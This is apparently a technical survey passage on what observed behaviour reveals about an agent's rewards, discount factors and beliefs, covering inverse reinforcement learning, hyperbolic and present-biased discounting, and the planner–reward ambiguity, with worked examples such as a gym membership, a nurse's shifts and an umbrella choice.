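The café equation has one solution, but other such equations can have more than one. Raising $\gamma$ makes the agent care more about the future, but it can also shrink the difference in future value between the two states being compared. In an example with three states and two actions, Abbring and Daljord find that discount factors of 0.34 and 0.95 both fit the same data. The log odds differ by 0.04 between the two states, which is about 0.34 times a difference in future value of 0.12, or 0.95 times a difference of 0.04. Each discount factor has its own reward function, which satisfies the restriction and reproduces every choice.

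Abbring and Daljord's Theorem 1 describes the values of $\gamma$ that remain possible in general. It assumes either that the log odds differ between the two states or that the right-hand side of the equation has a non-zero slope at $\gamma = 0$. The solutions are then isolated points, and only finitely many lie below any fixed number less than 1. This is because the right-hand side is a power series in $\gamma$, and a non-constant power series can't take the same value at infinitely many points that accumulate inside its interval of convergence. The theorem doesn't rule out infinitely many solutions accumulating at 1.

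In some problems, after $\rho$ further steps of the anchor action, it no longer matters whether the agent first chose $a$ or $J$. The equation is then a polynomial in the discount factor of degree at most $\rho$, so it has at most $\rho$ solutions. For the manager who replaces bus engines, $\rho$ is 1 if replacement is the anchor, because replacing the engine next month erases the effect of keeping the old one today. A suitable exclusion restriction then gives a single discount factor.

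Magnac and Thesmar had already proved that a different restriction always gives a single discount factor, provided it creates enough variation in the future. In the three-state example, it gives 0.31. But their restriction equates two quantities that each combine immediate rewards with future values, and Abbring and Daljord argue that it is hard to think of a real situation that would justify it. Applied papers often cite the theorem for restrictions on immediate rewards, to which it doesn't apply. One of them, a 2016 study of where people choose to live, assumed that past neighbourhood amenities help to predict future amenities but don't affect residents' enjoyment today. Abbring and Daljord's method can still use that restriction, but it may leave several possible discount factors.

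If no discount factor solves the equation, the exclusion restriction or some other part of the model must be wrong. Several restrictions give several equations, and a candidate discount factor must solve all of them. All this depends on knowing the distribution of the random shocks to payoffs. Norets and Tang showed that if the analyst assumes almost nothing about that distribution, every discount factor again fits the data, even when the reward has a known formula.

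### Options that depend on earlier choices

Schiraldi and Levy use variation in which options are available. In their model, the chance that an option is available depends on the agent's last $H$ choices. They prove that, if the histories in the data lead to different menus, choices identify the discount factor exactly when $H$ is at least 2. With $H = 1$, tomorrow's menu depends only on today's choice, so the analyst can explain the same choices with a discount factor of zero by adding the discounted value of the future to today's reward. With $H = 2$, tomorrow's menu also depends on yesterday's choice, so the adjusted reward would have to depend on it too, which the model does not allow.

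Suppose a nurse decides each evening whether to work a night shift or rest, and the hospital bars anyone from working three nights in a row. After a night of rest, she works 65% of the time. After a single night of work, when another shift is still allowed, she works 50% of the time. If she works again, she will have to rest tomorrow, whereas a nurse who rested last night can work tonight and still have a choice tomorrow. Having that choice is worth $-\log 0.5 = 0.69$ more than having to rest, so

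$$\log\frac{0.5}{0.5} - \log\frac{0.65}{0.35} = -0.69\,\gamma,$$

and her discount factor is 0.89. If she ignored the future, she would work equally often in both cases.

The calculation assumes that a shift is equally pleasant whether or not she worked the night before. If fatigue reduced the reward of the second shift by 0.3, her discount factor would be only 0.46. Schiraldi and Levy also allow rewards that depend on past choices, as in habits and addiction. The analyst must then know how the history affects the reward of at least one option. A history of at least two choices is again necessary, so a switching cost that depends only on the previous choice is not enough.

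Schiraldi and Levy also state that history-dependent menus identify the reward up to a constant, without an anchor. Potential shaping is a counterexample, because it changes no choice from any menu and the shaped reward still doesn't depend on history, as the model requires. The analyst can use the menus to learn how patient the nurse is, but still needs another assumption to find the reward in a problem with several states.

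### Plans that the agent later abandons

An exponential discounter with discount factor $\gamma$ gives weight $\gamma^t$ to a reward $t$ steps away. Many people don't seem to discount this way. In an example from Richard Thaler's work, people who would take one apple today over two tomorrow tend to prefer two apples in a year and a day to one in a year. A hyperbolic discounter, which uses the weight $1/(1+kt)$ for some $k > 0$ instead, can have both preferences. Once the year has passed, it will prefer one apple immediately to two the next day. Robert Strotz showed in 1955 that only exponential discounting rules out such reversals, which violate the stationarity axiom from the theory of time-separable preferences.

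Skalse and Abate (2025), in *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting*, illustrate the problem with a gym. At the start, an agent can buy a membership, with a reward of −1, or go home. If it buys, it can then exercise, with a reward of −16, and afterwards enjoy the benefits, with a reward of 30. It can also go home without exercising. Going home always pays 0 and ends the episode. The weights are $1/(1+t)$, or 1, 1/2 and 1/3 for the three steps. Seen from the start, the full plan is worth

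$$-1 - \frac{16}{2} + \frac{30}{3} = 1,$$

which is better than going home. Once the agent has bought the membership, exercising is worth

$$-16 + \frac{30}{2} = -1,$$

which is worse than going home. The rewards haven't changed, but the effort is now immediate and its weight has doubled, while the weight of the benefits has risen only by half.

What the agent does depends on how it deals with its own changes of mind. Skalse and Abate define three types:

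| Agent | How it chooses | At the start | After buying |
|---|---|---|---|
| Resolute | Keeps to the plan that was best at the start | Buys | Exercises |
| Naive | Follows the plan that looks best now and expects to keep to it | Buys | Goes home |
| Sophisticated | Does what is best now, given what it will really do later | Goes home | Would go home |

The sophisticated agent foresees that it would waste the membership, so it doesn't buy one. With exponential discounting, the three types behave the same. With the gym's rewards, an exponential discounter buys and exercises if its discount factor is above 0.59 and goes home if it is below, so it never buys a membership and then leaves. An analyst who watched the naive agent do this and assumed exponential discounting would have to conclude that the agent finds buying a membership rewarding in itself.

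### What the behaviour of these agents reveals

Skalse and Abate study identification using a noisy version of each type of agent, whose action probabilities are a softmax of that type's Q-function. With a noise level of 1, the naive agent buys a membership 73% of the time and the sophisticated agent 27% of the time. Both exercise 27% of the time after buying one. The analyst knows the environment, the noise level, the agent's type and its discount function, so only the reward is unknown.

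As before, the softmax policy determines only the differences between Q-values in each state. Skalse and Abate prove that the policy of a naive or sophisticated agent identifies the reward up to a modified form of potential shaping. Two rewards are indistinguishable exactly when, in each state, the agent's Q-values under one differ from those under the other by the same amount for every action. Any choice of these amounts corresponds to some reward, which the analyst can construct by working backwards from the last states in the episode. Unlike ordinary shaping, the modified form has no simple formula, because no one-step equation links the value of a state to the value of the next when the agent reweights the future at every step.

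In the gym example, an analyst can subtract 30 from the reward for both actions available after buying. This doesn't affect the choice between them. Seen from the start, it makes buying worse by half of 30, so the analyst adds 15 to the reward for buying:

| | Original reward | Altered reward |
|---|---|---|
| Buy a membership | −1 | 14 |
| Exercise | −16 | −46 |
| Go home after buying | 0 | −30 |
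| Enjoy the benefits | 30 | 30 |
| Go home at the start | 0 | 0 |
| **Return with a discount factor of 0.9:** buy, exercise and enjoy | 8.9 | −3.1 |
| **Return with a discount factor of 0.9:** go home at the start | 0 | 0 |

The naive agent behaves the same way under both rewards, and so does the sophisticated one. An exponential discounter with a discount factor of 0.9 should buy and exercise under the first reward, but go home under the second. So if an analyst regards the agent's changes of mind as mistakes and wants to advise it as a consistent planner would, even a perfect record of its behaviour may not show what to advise.

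Skalse and Abate prove (Theorem 9) that this can happen in almost any environment with episodes of bounded length. The environment needs only one state, other than the end of the episode, that the agent can make more or less likely to come next. If the agent's weight on the next step differs from $\gamma$, then for every true reward there is another that leads to the same behaviour but has different optimal policies for an exponential discounter with discount factor $\gamma$. In the gym example, the agent's weight on the next step is 1/2, so the theorem covers every discount factor except 0.5.

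Theorem 8 covers more discount functions but fewer environments. If the agent's weights differ from $\gamma^t$ at any delay an episode could reach, at least one environment has the same problem. For instance, hyperbolic weights of 1, 1/2 and 1/3 first differ from exponential weights of 1, 1/2 and 1/4 after two steps. Suppose the agent can end the episode at once or continue. Adding 10 to the reward for ending and 30 to the reward two steps later doesn't affect a hyperbolic agent's choice, because both additions are worth 10 to it, but the later addition is worth only 7.5 to an exponential discounter.

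Neither theorem depends on the agent being inconsistent, since the same problem arises when changing from one exponential discount factor to another. But if the agent is inconsistent, no exponential discount factor matches it, so an analyst who wants a consistent plan has to change the discounting.

### Bounded episodes and resolute agents

The results require every episode to end within a fixed number of steps, whatever the agent does. Without a restriction of this kind, a hyperbolic discounter that earned 1 at every step would have an infinite return, because $1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + \cdots$ grows without limit. The restriction means no state can occur twice in an episode, which excludes the Home and Work environment unless the agent faces a deadline and the state also records the time.

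Skalse and Abate do not exactly describe the ambiguity for resolute agents. A resolute agent discounts from the start of the episode, so its Q-values in a state depend on when it arrives. An altered reward leaves the agent's behaviour unchanged only if it shifts those Q-values equally for all actions at every possible arrival time. The backward construction may fail because the reward cannot depend on time.

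Theorem 9 includes resolute agents in its statement, but Skalse and Abate write out the proof only for naive agents and call the other cases analogous. The proof carries over to sophisticated agents but has a gap for resolute ones. It offsets a change in one reward with a change in the reward one step later, and uses the ratio between the first two discount weights to set the size of the second change. This works for all three types of agent in the gym example, because the agent makes the relevant choice on its first step. If that choice came one step later, a resolute agent would compare weights of 1/2 and 1/3. The later weight would be two thirds of the earlier one instead of half, so the two changes would no longer cancel.

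### Measuring present bias

Economists often use a simpler model of inconsistency, called quasi-hyperbolic discounting. Rewards at successive steps have weights $1, \beta\gamma, \beta\gamma^2, \beta\gamma^3, \ldots$, where $\gamma$ is the long-run discount factor and $\beta$, between 0 and 1, now measures present bias. Discounting is exponential if $\beta = 1$, and with a lower $\beta$ all future rewards lose the same extra fraction of their weight.

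Abbring, Daljord and Iskhakov (2025), in *Identifying Present-Biased Discount Functions in Dynamic Discrete Choice Models*, study sophisticated agents of this kind. They prove that, with an anchor, exactly one reward function fits the choices for each pair of $\beta$ and $\gamma$. Since these two parameters are unknown, they need at least two exclusion restrictions. Each gives a polynomial equation in $\beta$ and $\gamma$. In a problem with $T$ periods and restrictions in periods $t_a$ and $t_b$, at most $(T-t_a)(T-t_b)$ pairs can solve both equations, unless the two polynomials have a common factor.

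With three periods, the analyst can solve for $\beta$ and $\gamma$ directly. In the second period, the agent gives the last period a weight of $\beta\gamma$, so a restriction there identifies the product. In the first period, the agent gives the last period a weight of $\beta\gamma^2$, so a restriction there lets the analyst find $\gamma$, and dividing the product by $\gamma$ gives $\beta$. Data from only two periods cannot separate $\beta$ and $\gamma$, because they appear only as a product.

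In simulations of this example, Abbring and colleagues find that only the product $\beta\gamma$ is easy to estimate precisely, even though the data identify both numbers. An agent with $\beta = 0.7$ and $\gamma = 0.95$ and one with $\beta = 0.8$ and $\gamma = 0.83$ both give the next period a weight of about 0.66. They differ only in the weight of the period after that, which is 0.63 for the first and 0.55 for the second, and a finite sample may not show such a small difference clearly.

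These results assume that the agent correctly predicts its own behaviour, and Abbring and colleagues say that their approach doesn't readily extend to partly naive agents. Fang and Wang proposed an identification proof for such agents in a 2015 study of why women skip mammograms, but Abbring and Daljord later showed that the proof was incorrect. In 2019, Mahajan and colleagues identified the time preferences of partly naive agents using a three-period model and particular restrictions.

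Abbring and colleagues think that exclusion restrictions are poorly suited to identifying present bias, because they don't capture its defining feature, preference reversals. They suggest looking at commitment instead. A sophisticated agent may pay to lock away its savings, with no immediate benefit, because it expects to be tempted later. Schiraldi and Levy build commitment into their menus. One option commits the agent to a fixed action from the next step onwards, and another starts the same commitment one step later. Their Theorem 4 states that, with at least four options, choices identify the product $\beta\gamma$ if and only if menus depend on at least two past choices, and identify $\beta$ and $\gamma$ separately when menus depend on at least three. They argue that field experiments on commitment have usually offered people a single choice in a single period, which is not enough to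 separate $\beta$ from $\gamma$.

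## What if the model of how the agent chooses is wrong or unknown?

A discount function is only one part of a choice model. People also misjudge odds, act from habit and overlook options, and nobody has a complete account of how people's preferences lead to their choices. An analyst might therefore try to assume nothing about how people choose, and infer both the choice model and the reward from behaviour.

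### Splitting behaviour into a planner and a reward

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, show that an agent's reward function cannbe identified from its policy when the way it chooses is unknown. They use the term "planner" for the rule that turns a reward function into a policy, including any mistakes the agent makes. The analyst knows the environment and the agent's whole policy, and looks for a planner and a reward function that together produce that policy. The paper's first theorem is that every reward function belongs to some such pair. Its one-line proof combines the reward function with a planner that ignores it and always returns the observed policy.

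Here are four pairs that fit the agent that goes Home and stays there:

| Planner | Reward function |
|---|---|
| Takes the best plan | 1 for staying at Home, 0 otherwise |
| Takes the worst plan | −1 for staying at Home, 0 otherwise |
| Takes the action with the highest immediate reward | 1 for staying at Home or going there, 0 otherwise |
| Goes Home whatever the reward is | 0 for everything |

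An assistant trying to help this agent would keep it at Home if the first pair were right and move it elsewhere if the second were. Watching the agent in more environments would not reveal which pair is right, because an agent that takes the best plan for some reward function behaves, in every environment, exactly like one that takes the worst plan for the negative of that function.

If the assistant has to act anyway, then whatever policy it follows, there is a reward function under which it loses at least half as much as the largest loss possible for any policy and any reward function within the permitted bounds. Armstrong and Mindermann take this result from a 2017 paper by Tom Everitt and colleagues. The largest possible loss is the gap between the best and worst policies under some reward function. Under that function, the assistant's policy falls short of the best by some part of the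 gap. Under its negative, the best and worst policies change places, so the assistant's policy falls short by the rest of the gap, and one of the two parts must be at least half the gap.

Scientists also face theories that no data can distinguish. *Strong implication of preference uncertainty*, a forum post about this argument, points out that data never change the relative probability of two theories with identical predictions, and that a scientist can predict equally well with either. An assistant can't ignore the difference, because it would act on the reward function as well as predict with it.

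### Why a preference for simplicity does not help

Preferring simpler pairs gives little reason to reject the degenerate pairs in the third and last rows of the table, because these are never much more complex than the simplest pair that fits the agent's behaviour. Armstrong and Mindermann measure a pair's complexity by the length of the shortest computer program that writes out its planner and its reward function. Starting from the program for the simplest pair, one more instruction applies the planner to the reward function, which gives the policy. A few more instructions turn the policy into the pair in the last row, by adding a reward of zero, or into the pair in the third row, by giving a reward of 1 to each action that the policy takes. Putting a minus sign in front of both the planner and the reward function is also a short operation, so every pair is about as complex as its opposite.

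The result depends on the programming language, since a contrived language could give the right pair a one-character name. But someone would need to know the right pair to design that language. Two pairs of about the same complexity can also differ greatly in probability. Under the standard simplicity prior, each extra bit halves a pair's probability, so if the minus signs took ten bits, a pair would be about a thousand times as probable as its opposite. But it is hard to see where those bits would come from, since a program that searches for the worst plan need be no longer than one that searches for the best.

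The pair that people would consider right must also compete with the degenerate pairs, which Armstrong and Mindermann argue, but do not prove, are much simpler. A realistic planner has to specify the size of every bias in every situation. In one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. The policy includes what people paid, but someone still has to judge how much of it was bias. These judgements vary between cultures and individuals, and one person's may change over time, so they add information that the policy doesn't contain. If their conjecture is false, a simplicity prior might reject the degenerate pairs, but the near-tie between a reward function and its negative would remain.

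Other measures of simplicity do no better. The planner in the last row takes no longer to run than the policy, so counting running time does not penalise it. Limiting only the reward function's complexity favours a reward of zero, and limiting only the planner's complexity favours the third row.

### Assumptions and evidence that could settle it

Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that the analyst needs normative assumptions, which are assumptions about what the agent wants or how rational it is that cannot be established by observing its behaviour. People often agree about what others want and where they go wrong, so they must share some of these assumptions. The choice models in the earlier sections are very strong normative assumptions because each fully specifies the planner. Armstrong and Mindermann hope that much weaker assumptions, combined with data, would be enough.

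The agent's internal process is another source of evidence. In one example, Alice is playing poker and calls Bob's bet with a full house that loses only if he has both of the remaining tens. She may want his money and think, based on the cards, that he is unlikely to have both tens. Or she may want to flatter him by letting him win, and take his confident play as a sign that he has them. Calling is rational under both reward functions, even though they are exact opposites.

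If Alice were a computer program, the analyst could look at the code to see whether it estimates her chance of winning from the cards and calls if it is above one half, or estimates it from Bob's behaviour and calls if it is below one half. This only works if the analyst knows what the program's variables stand for, which is much harder to work out for a human brain. The analyst could also watch Alice in a game where she knew Bob's cards, but Armstrong and Mindermann point out that using this to decide between the two versions already involves many normative assumptions.

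Some researchers have tried to learn people's biases from data. Early methods started from a few specific biases, such as short-sighted planning and hyperbolic discounting, and inferred the bias and the preferences together. In 2019 Rohin Shah and colleagues learned the choice model itself, in a separate step from learning the reward. According to Skalse and Abate, Shah's group concluded that the approach faces significant practical challenges.

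The analyst can break the tie with a separate step that uses tasks where the reward is known. If someone is paid to be at Home and goes there, they are not choosing the worst plan. This step requires assuming that only the payment matters to the person in those tasks, and that the same biases apply in tasks where the reward is unknown. Another approach starts with a model of a noisily rational agent and lets the model adapt to systematic mistakes, which amounts to assuming that people are close to rational.

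### A choice model that is nearly right

In practice, analysts choose a model they know is only roughly correct. Skalse and Abate ask how far the agent can depart from the assumed model before the inference fails. They count the inference as successful only if every reward function that fits the agent's behaviour under the assumed model is equivalent to the true one, meaning that it has the same optimal policies or, more strictly, ranks policies in the same order. For the two noisy models, they also require the agent to take every action with positive probability.

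| Assumed model | Finds the right optimal policies if | Finds the right policy order if |
|---|---|---|
| Optimal | The agent fits the model exactly | Almost never, even without any error |
| Boltzmann-rational | The agent's most frequent actions in each state are exactly the optimal ones | Only the noise level is wrong |
| Entropy-regularised | The condition has no simple description | Only the entropy weight is wrong |

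The optimality model assumes that the observed actions are exactly the optimal ones, so the inferred set is wrong if the agent leaves out any optimal action or includes any suboptimal one.

The Boltzmann-rational model leaves more room for error. Suppose the agent has the invented reward, which is 1 for staying at Home, but presses the wrong button 10% of the time in both places. An analyst who assumes Boltzmann rationality with $\lambda = 1$ will infer that each wrong action is worse than the right one by $\log 9 = 2.20$. In fact, leaving Home is worse by 1.9 and staying at Work by 0.9. The analyst still correctly concludes that the best plan is to go Home and stay there. But under the true reward, settling at Work and going back and forth forever are equally bad for an agent starting at Home, whereas under the inferred reward, going back and forth is better by 10.4.

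An analyst can get even the optimal policies wrong if the agent values having more options. Suppose an entropy-regularised agent with $\lambda = 1$ chooses between a restaurant with a single dish worth 1 and another with ten dishes worth 0.5 each. Without discounting, the second restaurant is worth $0.5 + \log 10 = 2.80$ to this agent, including the bonus for randomness, so it goes there 86% of the time. An analyst who assumes Boltzmann rationality will conclude that the second restaurant is better by 1.80, although each of its dishes is worth 0.5 less.

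Skalse and Abate's general principle explains why the noise level is the only thing the analyst can get wrong and still infer the right policy order. An error in the model is harmless if the agent behaves exactly as the model predicts for another reward function that is equivalent to the true one. Of the changes to the reward that preserve the policy order, only a change of unit affects how either noisy agent behaves, and doubling the reward has the same effect as halving the noise level. The noise level may depend on the reward function, for example if people take more care when more is at stake, but it must be the same in every state. If our agent were twice as noisy at Work as at Home, the analyst would infer that mistakes at Work lose half as much reward as they do.

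Skalse and Abate expect new choice models to behave similarly. They prove that if a continuous model's predictions don't depend on the unit of reward, it must predict the same policy for every reward function. A useful continuous model's predictions must therefore depend on the unit for at least some reward functions, which makes it possible for an error in the noise level to be harmless.

They also state exactly which errors in the model keep the inferred reward within a given STARC distance of the true one. For a distance of at most 0.1, the agent must behave as the model predicts for some reward function close to the true one. Ignoring changes that preserve the ranking of policies, the two reward functions can differ by at most about 20% of the size of the true reward's standardised form. This condition is hard to use because it describes the error in terms of rewards, while analysts usually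 know only roughly how far the predicted behaviour is off.

### Opposite rewards with almost the same behaviour

A model that always predicts nearly the right action probabilities can still lead to a reward that is far from the right one. Theorem 71 of Skalse and Abate shows that this is ruled out only if reward functions that are far apart always produce clearly different policies. No continuous choice model meets this condition (Theorem 72). A model is continuous if small enough changes in the reward cause only small changes in the policy, as in both noisy models.

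The proof takes a reward function and its negative and shrinks both towards zero. Both policies approach the policy for a reward of zero, so they become as similar as one likes. Yet the STARC distance between the two reward functions stays at 1, its maximum, because it ignores the unit of reward. The table shows this for a Boltzmann-rational agent with $\lambda = 1$ and a discount factor of 0.9:

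| | Slightly likes staying at Home | Slightly dislikes staying at Home |
|---|---|---|
| Reward for staying at Home | 0.01 | −0.01 |
| All other rewards | 0 | 0 |
| Stays at Home | 50.5% | 49.8% |
| Stays at Work | 49.8% | 50.0% |

An analyst would need about 19,000 visits to Home to tell the two policies apart with reasonable confidence. If the choice model is wrong by one percentage point, the analyst may reach the opposite conclusion no matter how much data they have.

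Excluding small reward functions does not help. Skalse and Abate prove in Theorem 84 that the problem remains even if every reward function has the same fixed size, because shaping can make a reward function large without affecting behaviour. Adding the deposit of 10 from the earlier example gives rewards of 10 for leaving Home, −9 for going Home and 0 for staying at Work. The reward for staying at Home is then 1.01 for the agent that slightly likes it and 0.99 for the one that slightly dislikes it. The two reward functions are large and nearly identical, but they rank all policies in opposite orders.

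For the two noisy models, the analyst can avoid the problem by considering only reward functions whose size, after standardising, lies between two fixed positive numbers. Because standardising removes any deposit, small enough errors in the policy then cause only small errors in the reward. The lower limit excludes agents whose behaviour is almost random, and the upper limit excludes agents that almost never make a mistake. If an agent takes the worse of two actions once in 10,000 steps instead of once in 1,000, its policy changes by less than 0.1 percentage points, but the inferred penalty for the action rises from 6.9 to 9.2.

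A practitioner should therefore worry most about people who seem to choose almost at random and people who hardly ever err. Someone using an unfamiliar machine may press buttons nearly at random and still care a great deal about what it does. The agent in the table would lose only 0.1 in total by following the opposite reward, but that 0.1 is in units of the noise level, so the loss can be large when the noise is large.

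Evidence from applications is more reassuring than the worst case. Skalse and Abate report that Chan and colleagues (2021) tried many models from behavioural psychology and found that a wrong model could cause large errors in the inferred reward, but that less wrong models caused smaller errors. Rawat and Rust describe what they believe is the largest published application of inverse reinforcement learning, in which researchers fitted a reward function with 360 million parameters to 110 million Google Maps trips and improved a measure of the quality of recommended routes by 16 to 24%. However, accurate prediction matters more than finding the true reward when suggesting routes on roads that people already use.

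### A wrong discount factor or a wrong environment

The analyst also has to specify the agent's discount factor and the environment's transition probabilities. Skalse and Abate prove that any error in either one, however small, can put the inferred reward at a STARC distance from the true reward that is at least 0.5 or arbitrarily close to it. The discounting result holds for any choice model whose predictions don't change under potential shaping, in any environment where actions affect what happens next. The transition result holds for any choice model whose predictions don't change under successor redistribution. All three standard models meet both conditions.

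The figure of 0.5 comes from the earlier results on transfer. If the agent's discount factor is 0.9 and the analyst judges rewards by another value, some pairs of reward functions produce identical behaviour but are at distance 1 by the analyst's standard. The analyst infers the same reward function in both cases, so it must be at least 0.5 from one of them. If the analyst judges by 0.9 but infers with another value, the reward functions that fit the data include pairs at distance 1, and nothing in the data prevents the analyst from choosing the wrong one.

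This worst case requires a large hidden deposit, which a correct anchor rules out. Suppose the analyst knows that staying has zero reward in both places but assumes a discount factor of 0.89 instead of the true 0.9. From the Home and Work record, the analyst infers rewards of −5.19 for leaving Home and 3.80 for going Home, when the true values are −5.62 and 4.23. The STARC distance between the inferred and true reward functions is less than 0.02. If the anchor is also wrong, the worst case remains possible.

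Analysts can also be wrong about which options the agent had. Skalse and Abate cite a 2020 finding by Freedman and colleagues that such mistakes are sometimes catastrophic. *Learning Sequential Mobility Choice* warns that a flexible reward function can absorb the effects of unavailable alternatives, data errors and congestion. If the analyst doesn't know that a bridge is closed to lorries, the fitted reward will show lorry drivers strongly disliking the bridge. The model will fit their routes very well but wrongly predict that they would still avoid the bridge after it opened to them.

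### False beliefs that look like preferences

An analyst who knows the environment perfectly may still be wrong about what the agent believes. Suppose someone decides each morning whether to carry an umbrella. Carrying it has a reward of $-1$, getting wet has an unknown reward of $-w$, and the person thinks it will rain with probability $q$. If they choose by a softmax with $\lambda = 1$, the log odds of carrying the umbrella are $qw - 1$. They carry it 73% of the time, so $qw = 2$. It actually rains on 20% of days, and an analyst who assumes the person knows this will infer that $w = 10$. If the person thinks it rains on half of all days, $w$ is 4.

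The two explanations predict different responses to information. If the person learns the true frequency of rain, they will still carry the umbrella 73% of the time if getting wet costs 10, but only 45% of the time if it costs 4. The analyst needs a situation where the belief is known to tell the two explanations apart. If it is already raining when the person leaves, $q$ is 1. Someone who then takes the umbrella 95% of the time has $w - 1 = 3$, so getting wet costs 4 and they must believe that it rains half the time. This assumes that getting wet is as unpleasant on those mornings as on any other.

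In a sequential problem, the reward that a false belief imitates has a simple form. Let $P$ be the true transition probabilities, $\tilde P$ the ones that an entropy-regularised agent believes in, and $\tilde V$ the value function that the agent computes from its beliefs. An analyst who assumes that the agent knows $P$ will find that this reward function fits perfectly:

$$\hat r(s,a) = r(s,a) + \gamma \sum_{s'} \big(\tilde P(s' \mid s,a) - P(s' \mid s,a)\big)\,\tilde V(s').$$

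The second term is the discounted value of what the agent expects to happen, minus the discounted value of what will actually happen. Adding the discounted future value under $P$ to both sides verifies the formula, because the terms in $P$ cancel and leave the Q-values that the agent uses.

Suppose the Home and Work agent has the deposit reward, and half of its attempts to leave Home have begun to fail without its knowing. It still stays at Home 80% of the time, because it expects every attempt to take it to Work, which has a value of 0. Attempts now actually lead to a value of 5 on average. The analyst assumes the agent knows this, and so infers a reward for leaving of $8.39 - 0.9 \times 5 = 3.89$ instead of 8.39. The analyst will also predict that the agent's behavior won't change when it learns about the failures, but the agent will then stay at Home only 12% of the time. With the myopic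 reward, the agent's false belief would cause neither error.

According to Rawat and Rust's review, published in August 2026, structural econometrics tries to infer both preferences and beliefs from observed behaviour, by estimating the discount factor, the reward function and the transition probabilities together. Choices alone cannot determine all three. In the Home and Work example, a researcher would have to infer four rewards, four beliefs and a discount factor from two probabilities.

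Rawat and Rust's framework is manageable because it assumes that the agent's beliefs about how the state changes match the actual transition probabilities. This assumption, which economists call rational expectations, lets the analyst estimate beliefs by counting transitions and use the choices to learn about the reward. It is most plausible for people in familiar situations, such as commuters who have made the same trip for years, and least plausible just after a policy change. Rawat and Rust note that if people are gradually learning how rewarding their options are, the state must also include their current beliefs, which the analyst does not observe.
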